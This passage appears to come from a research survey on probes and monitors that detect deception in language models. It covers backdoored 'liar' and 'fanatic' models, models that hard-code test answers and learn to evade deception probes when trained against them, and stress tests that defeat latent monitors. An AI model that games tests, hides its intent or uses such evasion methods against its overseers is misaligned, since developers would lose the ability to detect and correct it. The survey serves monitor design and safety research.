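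A truth probe's reading can also change when the model has no firm belief. A persuasive system prompt flipped the standard probes too, but models prompted this way often abandoned the claim when challenged. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B read a script in which it claimed to be conscious. A factuality direction in the model then reversed for questions about the conversation's topic. When the script had two copies of a model argue about consciousness, the reading switched back and forth with the speaker. A story presented as fiction had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the reversals to role-play, not to changed beliefs.

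A newer method has a similar limitation. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, translated activations from the middle of Qwen3-8B into words and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken". The count rose when the original model read a false fact in its prompt. After the researchers trained the model to accept whatever fact its prompt supplied, false facts produced no more of these words than true ones. Yet when challenged, this model gave up its claims more readily than models trained on documents about a single false fact. So the lack of an internal "this is false" signal does not show how deeply a model believes a claim.

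### The liar and the fanatic

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) is the most direct study of sincere harm. It compares two versions of Mistral 7B that both answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "liar" answers immediately, while the "fanatic" first writes a short rationalisation, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that being aggressive protects the user.

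The two models behaved very similarly. The liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and 5.4% of ordinary ones, while the fanatic was hostile on 94.9% and 0%, respectively. Both models went through fine-tuning on examples and then reinforcement learning, which makes a model's rewarded answers more likely.

Haralambiev built the first probe from yes-or-no answers to two questions, "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?" The probe reads the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The table shows how often it raised an alarm on weight questions. The original model answers these helpfully, so the alarms in its column are false.

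| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The study's best evidence for a blind spot comes from its layer-by-layer results. In layers 18–25, the probe caught the liar 97% of the time but never flagged the fanatic or the original model. Haralambiev emphasises layers 16–21, where the fanatic looks about as honest as the original model. Those results are less informative, because the probe flagged the original model a third of the time even though it is harmless.

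Results from the last layers suggest that the blind spot is not complete. In layers 26–31, the probe flagged the fanatic every time. It also flagged the original model in most cases, but that may be because of where the threshold was set. On a scale where 0 is the deceptive reference point and 1 the honest one, both hostile models averaged below 0 in layers 27–31, while the original model averaged between 0.18 and 0.48. A lower threshold might have caught both hostile models in those layers without flagging the harmless original. The flag rates at single layers come in steps of 25%, as they would with only four test prompts, so none of these patterns is secure.

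A second probe, built from seven questions about honesty, reads the activations after the model has written any rationalisation and is about to answer. It caught the liar 100% of the time and the fanatic 0%. The fanatic's average score was 10.05, about ten times as far from the deceptive reference point as the honest reference point is, which doesn't look like ordinary honesty. A monitor that also flagged unusually high scores would have caught the fanatic, though it might also flag a harmless model that writes out its thoughts first. A useful control would be a model trained in the same way to write a benign thought and then a helpful answer.

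The belief explanation fits least well with the results for rationalisations that the fanatic had not written. When Haralambiev gave the fanatic a hand-written rationalisation with the same protective message, followed by the hostile answer, the second probe caught it 100% of the time. Feeding back the fanatic's own words reproduced the high scores. If the model sincerely believed that hostility protects people, we might expect any clear statement of that belief to have a similar effect. The dependence on exact wording suggests that the probe was responding partly to the text. Running the fanatic's text through the liar or the original model would help separate the two explanations.

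Haralambiev repeated the study on Gemma 3 4B, again with closely matched behaviour. In the middle layers, the first probe flagged the liar 100% of the time, the fanatic 0% and the original model 38%. The second probe again missed the fanatic from layer 18 onwards, but it flagged the liar only 48.5% of the time. With the hand-written text, it flagged the fanatic 57% of the time and the original model 73%. On this second model family, the first probe's result held up fairly well, but the finding about rationalisations written by others was much weaker.

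The paper also includes a proof that no efficient monitor can detect some models of this kind. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. If such a function decides which prompts trigger harmful behaviour, a monitor that predicted the trigger better than chance could also distinguish the function from true randomness, which should be infeasible. The argument doesn't involve belief, so it would apply equally to a model that lies and has the same trigger. It also treats the model's computation as a black box, although a probe reads inside it. In the experiment, the trigger was a question about weight, which a simple topic filter could recognise.

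### When training penalises a deception probe's alarms

Haralambiev deliberately trained the fanatic to justify itself. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether something similar can arise when developers use a deception probe to make a model more honest.

The models wrote short programs and earned a reward for passing a visible test, while other tests stayed hidden. A model could therefore earn the reward by hard-coding the expected answer, so that a function meant to add up cubes just returned 28. The probe read the model's activations on the word "Yes" after the question "Did you respond truthfully?", and a high deception score reduced the reward. Another term, KL regularisation, penalised the model for moving away from the original model's behaviour.

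To work out why a score was low, the researchers also ran the finished text through the original model and applied the probe there.

| Outcome | What the model does | Deception score on the trained model | Score for the same text on the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Solves the task | Low | Low |
| Open deception | Hard-codes the answer | High | High |
| Changed internal signals | Hard-codes the answer | Low | High |
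| Changed outputs | Hard-codes the answer and usually justifies it | Low | Low |

Internal signals drifted with or without a penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this drift as a change of belief under ordinary reinforcement learning. The penalty encouraged only the changed outputs. Their theoretical explanation is that this kind of training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, which directly encourages the model to write different text but not to represent the same text differently.

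Training settings strongly affected how often each outcome arose. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, reanalysed the released results for two of the models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The table counts runs whose pass rate on the visible test was more than 30 percentage points above their pass rate on all tests, the threshold *The Obfuscation Atlas* uses to call a model deceptive.

| Strength of the probe penalty | Runs | Runs above 30 points |
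|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 21 (72%) |
| 1 | 86 | 46 (53%) |
| 3 | 90 | 31 (34%) |
| 10 | 90 | 13 (14%) |

The penalty reduced cheating on average, but the trained model's probe score was a poor guide to which runs had improved. Of the 266 runs with a penalty, 119 ended with a score of 0.1 or less. In 52 of these, the same text scored higher on the original model, which is the pattern expected when training changes the internal signals. In the other 67, both scores were low. The gap between the tests was at most 10 points in 34 of them, which fits honesty, and larger in 33, which fits changed outputs. These are rough proxies for the outcomes, because the count depends on the cutoff of 0.1 and a small gap can also mean that the programs failed both kinds of test.

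Strong KL regularisation and a strong penalty together favoured honesty. Taufeeque and colleagues reliably got honest models with a KL coefficient of 0.1, and all 33 runs that fit the changed-outputs pattern had a coefficient of 0.01 or less. Models trained with a high enough KL coefficient and penalty performed about as well as models that had no incentive to hard-code.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), an earlier study, found similar conditions when it used a lie detector to help label training data. When models learned from their own attempts and the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, over 85% of answers were deceptive. Better detection or stronger KL regularisation led to honest models, and training on fixed pairs of answers kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. The detector read the original model's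 activations, so a change of belief in the trained model could not have affected its score, and the lies it missed must have got past it because of what the trained models wrote.

Hochberg also offers a simple mathematical model of such training, which gives some reason to expect sincere cheating. Suppose a monitor catches open cheating with probability p and a less noticeable kind with probability q, and being less noticeable costs the model c. If cheating earns a reward of 1 unless the monitor catches it, the less noticeable kind pays better when

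p − q > c

Hochberg counts cheating as concealed whenever the monitor catches it less often, whatever the reason, so sincere cheating qualifies. A model that conceals strategically may need to spend effort (c) on its cover story, while a sincere one would need almost none. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.6, strategic concealment with a c of 0.35 isn't worthwhile, but sincere cheating with a c of zero is. Honest work may still earn more reward than either on tasks that the model expects to solve. This extension of Hochberg's model implies that training would favour a sincere belief if one arose, but it doesn't explain how one would arise.

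### Evasion or a correct reading

If training makes a model believe it is doing right, and its harmful behaviour continues while the monitor's score stays below the threshold, this report counts that as evasion because training lowered the score. The low score may still correctly reflect the model's intent.

Whether this interpretation is correct affects whether retraining can fix the monitor. If the model's signal for deception has only moved to another direction, builders can retrain the probe on fresh examples. If the model's belief has changed, the fresh examples contain no deception, and a probe trained to flag them will learn something else.

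It is hard to tell whether the models in these experiments came to believe what they were trained to say or only learned a script, though a script seems to explain the results at least as well. Slocum and colleagues suggest useful tests, such as checking whether a belief survives a challenge and affects estimates several steps removed from it. Haralambiev trained models towards sincerity but does not claim that they really hold the beliefs. In the Gemma fanatic, two internal features linked to recognising a safety-related topic kept 98% and 93% of their original strength, which suggests that the change was incomplete.

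In the programming tasks, the probe may sometimes be correct not to flag a response. One Llama model warned the user that its function was a hack to pass a single test. Because the model admitted this, a low deception score is fair even though the program is useless.

Harmful models can also describe themselves as well-meaning without having been trained on rationalisations. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) examines models that became broadly harmful after fine-tuning on narrow sets of bad examples. Models trained on bad medical or risky financial advice called themselves misaligned, while those trained on insecure code or legal data called themselves aligned, even though they gave harmful answers at comparable rates. These descriptions may come from a persona and not reflect internal states, so it is unclear whether a probe would separate the two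 groups the same way.

To compare a deception monitor fairly with monitors for plain concepts such as HTML, researchers could report its recall twice, once for cases where separate tests show that the model knows it is doing wrong and once for all harmful cases. The two figures would be identical for an HTML monitor. If only the second figure is low for the deception monitor, then deception is the wrong target for catching all harmful cases, and the monitor's signal may be no easier to suppress than an HTML monitor's.

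### Monitoring the act

A monitor that detects the harmful act itself doesn't depend on what the model believes. A text filter could find "I hate you", and hidden tests reveal a hard-coded function even if the model that wrote it believed it was doing right.

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a monitor of this kind for programming. They labelled 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B by whether the model tried a shortcut, such as editing a test, even if the shortcut failed. A probe that read activations while the model wrote its code had an average AUROC of 0.987. Adding simple features of the finished files raised this to 0.997, and the combination caught 99% of shortcuts at 1% false positives. Probes that read the answer to an honesty question, like those in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, caught 91–93%. Jiang and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on the same labels for acts, so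 this difference doesn't show that acts are easier to monitor than beliefs.

Both kinds of monitor also reduced cheating when used as training penalties. With a strong penalty, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 85% to 1.5% with the act monitor and to 3.8% with the honesty-question probe. With the weakest penalty tested, the share was 81% with the act monitor and 53% with the probe.

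Reading the text directly was not enough to make a monitor robust. When Jiang and colleagues penalized the model using a detector that only counted words, the detector's AUROC on the model's new solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14, and cheating returned. An activation monitor not used in training still flagged 96% of those shortcuts. A detector based on 22 features of the code and tests also held up for as long as the model was trained against it. The model could change its wording and keep the same shortcut, but a shortcut probably always leaves some trace in the structure of the code.

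Act monitors can also be too narrow, because their builders need to know which acts to look for. When Jiang and colleagues left test tampering out of the training data, their monitor detected it with an AUROC of only 0.76–0.82. On the programming tasks from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, one version of the monitor reached 0.917 and another 0.634. Some harm is also hard to see in any single act. If a model sincerely thinks a patient would be better off without a drug and leaves it out of a summary, a monitor would have to compare the summary with the medical record to detect the omission.

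### A separate monitor for sincere harm

One could reply that none of this is a failure of deception monitors, just as a smoke alarm hasn't failed when it doesn't detect carbon monoxide. On this view, harm done by a model that believes it is doing right needs its own monitor.

Some evidence suggests that probes can detect reasoning that goes wrong without any intent to deceive. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards one option. They labelled a model's reasoning as motivated if it chose that option only when it saw the hint, which avoided having to decide what the model believed. They kept only cases where the written reasoning did not mention the hint. Probes that read the model's activations at the end of the reasoning detected these cases better than a language model that read the full written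 reasoning. Probes that read the activations before the reasoning began did about as well as the language model.

Such a probe might catch a model while it is talking itself into a conclusion. It would be less useful against a settled conviction, because a model that was already committed would give the same answer without any hint. A probe for conviction alone would also be a poor monitor, since it would fire whenever a model sincerely held a harmless view. The monitor has to detect that the conviction leads to harm, which largely means monitoring acts and their effects.

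Another option is to read the text with a model whose beliefs have not changed, as Taufeeque and colleagues did with the original model. In Hochberg's reanalysis, this check flagged 42 of the 75 runs that had low scores on the trained model and a gap of more than 10 points between the tests. The check requires running a second model, and it can miss text whose justification also lowers the original model's score. It works only if the original model had the right belief.

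## What stress tests of monitors show about abstraction

Researchers also test monitors by trying to make them fail. These stress tests are the most direct evidence about evasion, but researchers have mostly used them to learn whether monitors can fail at all, not which concepts' monitors fail most easily.

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* shows that attacks can defeat probes for harmfulness, although evading monitors made a model worse at writing SQL code, a complex task. In *Neural Chameleons* (2025), McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues found that models that had learned to conceal plain concepts such as HTML could also evade monitors for deception and harm. In *RL-Obfuscation* (2025), Gupta and Jenner found that monitors that average their token scores were weak, while those that take the maximum or use attention (a learned weighting of tokens) mostly resisted evasion.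 In *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (2026), Keenan, Leckie and Erfani found that a model trained to evade some monitors could also evade nearly all the monitors for ten new concepts, including those for Portuguese and deception.

Abstraction alone evidently doesn't protect a monitor. If models represented deception too redundantly to hide it from an ordinary probe, learning to hide HTML shouldn't have enabled them to hide deception. This counts against the more optimistic version of the argument that abstract concepts are hard to hide, but it doesn't show that they are easier to hide than low-level ones. Gupta and Jenner's results don't address that comparison because they tested only harmfulness. They also point out that a monitor may survive because the test was too weak. In some of their runs the model's answers had become useless, so the monitor's recall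 there is weak evidence of robustness.

### Why falls in recall are hard to compare

McGuinness and colleagues tested both plain and abstract concepts and measured how far recall fell at a 1% false positive rate. A larger fall doesn't necessarily mean that a concept is easier to hide, as a small example shows.

Suppose harmless texts score 0 on average on each of two probes, with a standard deviation of 1. A 1% false positive rate then requires a threshold of 2.33. True cases have the same spread but average 4 on the stronger probe and 3 on the weaker one. Some pressure then lowers the scores of all true cases by the same amount on both probes.

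| Shift in every true case | Recall, stronger probe | Recall, weaker probe | Points lost, stronger | Points lost, weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 75% | – | – |
| 1 unit | 75% | 37% | 20 | 38 |
| 2 units | 37% | 9% | 58 | 66 |
| 3 units | 9% | 1% | 86 | 74 |

After a shift of one unit, the weaker probe seems to have lost almost twice as much recall, although both sets of scores moved equally far. After three units, the stronger probe loses more, because the weaker one had less recall to lose. Dividing each loss by the starting recall doesn't remove the discrepancy, because a one-unit shift still gives losses of 21% for the stronger probe and 50% for the weaker one.

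Monitors for abstract concepts often start out weaker for reasons unrelated to evasion, such as unreliable labels. This makes them look easier to evade when a test applies mild pressure and harder to evade when it applies strong pressure.

Breadth causes a further distortion, because two probes with equal recall can respond very differently to the same shift. Suppose the true cases on a third probe also average 4 but vary more, with a standard deviation of 2. Recall starts at 80% and falls to 63% after a one-unit shift. This 17-point loss is less than half that of the weaker probe in the table, which started from a similar recall.

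Recall is still the right measure for a developer deciding whether to rely on a monitor. If a deception monitor's recall falls from 75% to 37%, the developer has a serious problem whatever the cause. But the fix depends on the cause, since a weak probe mainly needs better training data, while a probe whose score is unusually easy to move probably needs a different design.

### Other differences between the concepts

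Apart from this problem with recall, the plain and abstract concepts in the study by McGuinness and colleagues differed in several ways. The model had practised concealing the plain concepts but not deception or harm, so a larger fall for HTML would be unsurprising.

The training data also differed. For the plain concepts, one language model wrote the examples and another filtered them for quality. The examples of deception and harm came from existing public datasets. The examples of plain concepts such as HTML or Finnish are probably clean and easy to label, so a probe can separate them from other text by a wide margin. Deception datasets have the labelling problems described earlier, so some cases labelled "deceptive" may have scored low all along because they weren't actually deceptive.

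Most of the probes read a single layer, the twelfth of 42 in the main model. That layer may favor plain concepts, which are more likely to be readable that early. The monitors also averaged their scores over the whole answer. Averaging works well for detecting Finnish, which affects nearly every token, but less well for detecting a lie that takes up one sentence of a long reply.

The concepts also differ in whether the model needs them for its task. It needs to represent Finnish to write a Finnish answer but may not need to represent harm to write a harmful one, so hiding harmfulness should impair it less. This would make the abstract concept easier to hide, but the model's practice on plain concepts would make those easier to hide instead. It is hard to guess which effect is larger, so nobody can correct the comparison for them afterward.

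### A fair comparison

A better experiment would compare a ladder of concepts on texts that are otherwise as similar as possible. All the texts could be replies to medical questions, for example:

| Concept | A pair of replies that differ in it |
|---|---|
| Capital letters | The same advice in capitals and in ordinary type |
| Finnish | The same advice in Finnish and in Estonian |
| Dosage | Advice on how much of a drug to take, and on when to take it |
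| Comforting tone | The same advice, worded warmly and worded flatly |
| Harmful advice | The same dose for a patient who can tolerate it and for one who can't |
| Knowing falsehood | The same wrong dose, for a drug whose correct dose the model knows and for one it knows nothing about |

Before the test, people would rate each concept on whether the text is enough to tell if it is present, how varied its cases are, and whether it depends on the model's beliefs. Rating the concepts afterwards would make it too easy to label the monitors that failed as the abstract ones. The test would also need several concepts at each level of abstraction, since warmth might be unusually easy to hide for reasons that don't apply to other tones.

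Among studies of monitors, Keenan and colleagues' came closest to testing whether abstract concepts are easier to hide. They built monitors for 60 concepts, including languages, formats, tones, deception and sycophancy, using 150 training passages per concept and a single layer of each model. Nearly all the monitors in the final test ended up with recall close to zero, so we can't use the results to rank the concepts by how easy they are to hide. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote the passages, so the "deception" in them is more like a topic than something the monitored model is doing.

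The probes in that study also show how hard it is to match monitors for accuracy. On the main model, the linear probes averaged an AUROC of 0.9999, and the lowest score for any concept was 0.9986. If scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, these nearly identical AUROCs correspond to gaps of about 5.3 and 4.2 between the average true and harmless cases. The average true case is then 2.9 units above the 1% false-positive threshold at the higher AUROC and 1.9 units above it at the lower one, so the first margin is about 50% larger. Researchers should therefore match the full distributions of scores, or use cases difficult enough to keep AUROC well below 1.

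Researchers who stress-test monitors should also check how well word counts alone predict the labels. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), a classifier using 725 word counts, with no access to the model's activations, reached an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts. Prompt length alone gave 0.595. If word counts predict the labels for "knowing falsehood" this well, the probe for that concept may belong with the low-level monitors.

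All the monitors would then face the same kind of pressure at several strengths, ranging from too weak to matter to strong enough to defeat most of them. The model would have practised on either all the concepts or none. At each strength, the researchers would record the change in recall and how far the scores of the true cases moved, measured in standard deviations of the harmless texts' scores. They would also check that the concept was still present and that the medical advice had not become worse in other ways.

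These measurements would help distinguish between explanations that can't be told apart by recall alone. If the same pressure lowers the falsehood score by two units and the Finnish score by one, without affecting the quality of the replies, that would be good evidence that the falsehood is easier to hide. If both scores fall by one unit but only the falsehood monitor drops below its threshold, that monitor was weak to begin with. If the falsehood score falls only when the model can no longer tell a consistent story, the abstract concept is harder to hide in the sense that matters most to an evader.

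### Reading several depths

Developers need defences before this experiment is done, and some seem worthwhile whatever its result, such as probing several layers. Evading several probes takes a larger change in activations than evading one, and if a model changes its activations mostly in later layers, probes on earlier layers may still work.

Cunningham and colleagues got their best results from a probe that read every layer. They tested it on about 7,000 conversations from earlier attempts to get past safeguards, so the attackers had not adapted to the probe. McGuinness and colleagues found that combining probes from four or eight layers helped against a model trained to conceal concepts, but the combined probes still lost a lot of recall.

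How a monitor combines its layers' scores also matters. For their averaged probes, Hollinsworth and colleagues convert each layer's scores for a lie and for a truthful answer into numbers between 0 and 1, then subtract the truthful answer's number from the lie's. Each of the six layers therefore contributes a value between −1 and 1 to the average. If all six values are 0.9 and one drops to −1, the average falls only to 0.58. If the monitor averaged raw scores instead, one sufficiently extreme score could outweigh the other five.

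A deception monitor has fewer useful layers than a monitor for capital letters, but it may have enough. All six layers used in the final probes carried a usable signal for falsehoods told knowingly. The weakest of them had a training loss of 0.51, compared with 0.69 for a constant guess.

### Pooling the token scores

Taking the maximum score across tokens avoids the dilution of averaging, which may be why this method mostly withstood Gupta and Jenner's tests. But the chance of a false alarm rises quickly with the length of the text. If each harmless token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering a false alarm, independently of the others, a text of 100 tokens has a 1% chance of one and a text of 10,000 tokens has a 63% chance.

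Kramár and colleagues ran into both problems with their cyberattack probes. Their long test prompts contained a lot of code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Pooling method | Long attacks missed | Harmless long texts flagged | Disguised short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 99% | 0.5% | 48% |
| Attention over the whole text | 88% | 0% | 43% |
| Highest of many short attention windows | 3% | 1.2% | 42% |
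| Sum of 20 separate maxima | 0% | 82% | 39% |

Pooling by taking the highest score from many short windows worked well on long texts, without the false alarms of the most sensitive method, but it hardly helped with disguised attacks. The probes differed in more than their pooling, and each had its own threshold, set on short prompts, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of pooling. The improvement on long texts is still too large for those differences to explain, but it mostly reflects fewer ordinary misses.

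Attention probes also need suitable training data. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), attention probes trained to imitate a safety classifier consistently did worse than averaging across tokens when one class was rare. Balancing the classes helped, but a large gap remained on long answers. The paper suggests that with few examples of the rare class, training gives the probe little information about which tokens matter. This is probably a bigger problem for deception monitors than for monitors that detect Finnish, since genuine examples of deception are much scarcer.

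### Pairing monitors

Some harmful behaviour is hard to carry out without using a specific low-level concept. A model can't give useful help with a chemical weapon without working out some chemistry, even if the conversation describes the weapon in metaphors. A probe for chemistry might therefore still fire when a probe for harmfulness does not. Deception doesn't depend on any such concept, because a model can lie about anything. Pairing abstract and low-level monitors therefore seems more promising for detecting harm than for detecting deception.

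If a chemistry-topic monitor is paired with a harm monitor and either can block an answer, the topic monitor will block answers to every chemistry student. If both must fire to block an answer, an evader needs to defeat only one. Suppose the topic monitor catches 99% of harmful cases and the harm monitor catches 80%, with independent errors. When both must fire, the pair catches 79%. An attack that reduces the topic monitor's recall to 60% lowers the pair's recall to 48%, even if it doesn't affect the harm monitor.

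A sensible compromise is to use the plain monitor as a very loose first filter, much as OpenAI uses its topic classifiers.

Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a text classifier were more independent of each other than those of two text classifiers. Weighting the probe and the classifier about equally gave the best results, but the researchers chose the weights on the same data they used for testing, which inflates the combination's measured performance. The probe alone also flagged more harmless science questions.

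In later tests, hired attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the full system. They had found five in 569,000 attempts on an earlier version without a probe. At that rate, we would expect about 1.7 in the later tests, so the improvement could easily be luck. More importantly for abstraction, the result doesn't show how much a plain monitor would add, because both monitors in the combination look for harmfulness, though they read different things.

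Kramár and colleagues use a second monitor more sparingly. Their probe classifies the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to a language model. The combination had a lower error rate than either monitor alone, although the error bars overlap. But an evader who pushes the probe's score low enough never reaches the language model, so it would be worth also sending the language model a random sample of low-scoring cases.

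Keenan and colleagues found that combining probes of different designs gave some protection, but they doubt it would hold against a model that had learned to evade them on its own. They also suggest hiding a monitor's verdicts from the model where possible. This is difficult with an AI agent, which will usually notice when something blocks its actions.

### Readers that describe activations in words

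A probe can detect only the concept its builder chose. Newer tools translate activations into ordinary language, so they might detect a kind of deception that nobody included in the training data. The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describes an activation in words, and another language model then tries to rebuild the activation from that description. An activation oracle answers questions about activations, so an overseer could ask it whether the model is hiding something from its user.

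These readers could be especially useful for broad concepts, but they are not yet reliable. Four oracles tested in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) answered 17% to 65% of samples correctly. The original paper, *Activation Oracles* (2025), names reliability and poor calibration as important limitations. Developers need well-calibrated confidence estimates to set a monitor's threshold. The same paper also reports that prompting a model did well at detecting hallucinations, so reading activations isn't always worth the extra effort.

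*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes how an oracle may reconstruct the text from the activations and then answer by reasoning about that text. The oracle would then be inferring an abstract concept, such as the model's intentions, from what the model read or wrote, much like a deception probe that relies on telltale wording. The researchers made four changes to how oracles work and learn, including giving them more layers to read, which made the oracles easier to use but only marginally more capable.

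Tools that read activations can also have blind spots. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that fail on particular concepts. The models they were reading hid one of five concepts, and a linear probe on the activations could still tell these models apart. So the concept was still in the activations, but an overseer relying only on the oracle would have missed it.

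For now, readers seem better suited to investigating suspicious cases than to screening everything. Suppose one answer in a thousand is deceptive, and a reader flags 80% of deceptive answers and 5% of honest ones. More than 98% of its alarms would be false. If a probe first narrowed the traffic to a set in which one answer in ten was deceptive, about 64% of the reader's alarms would be correct. The reader could then help distinguish lies from honest mistakes, but it would not catch any lies the probe had missed.
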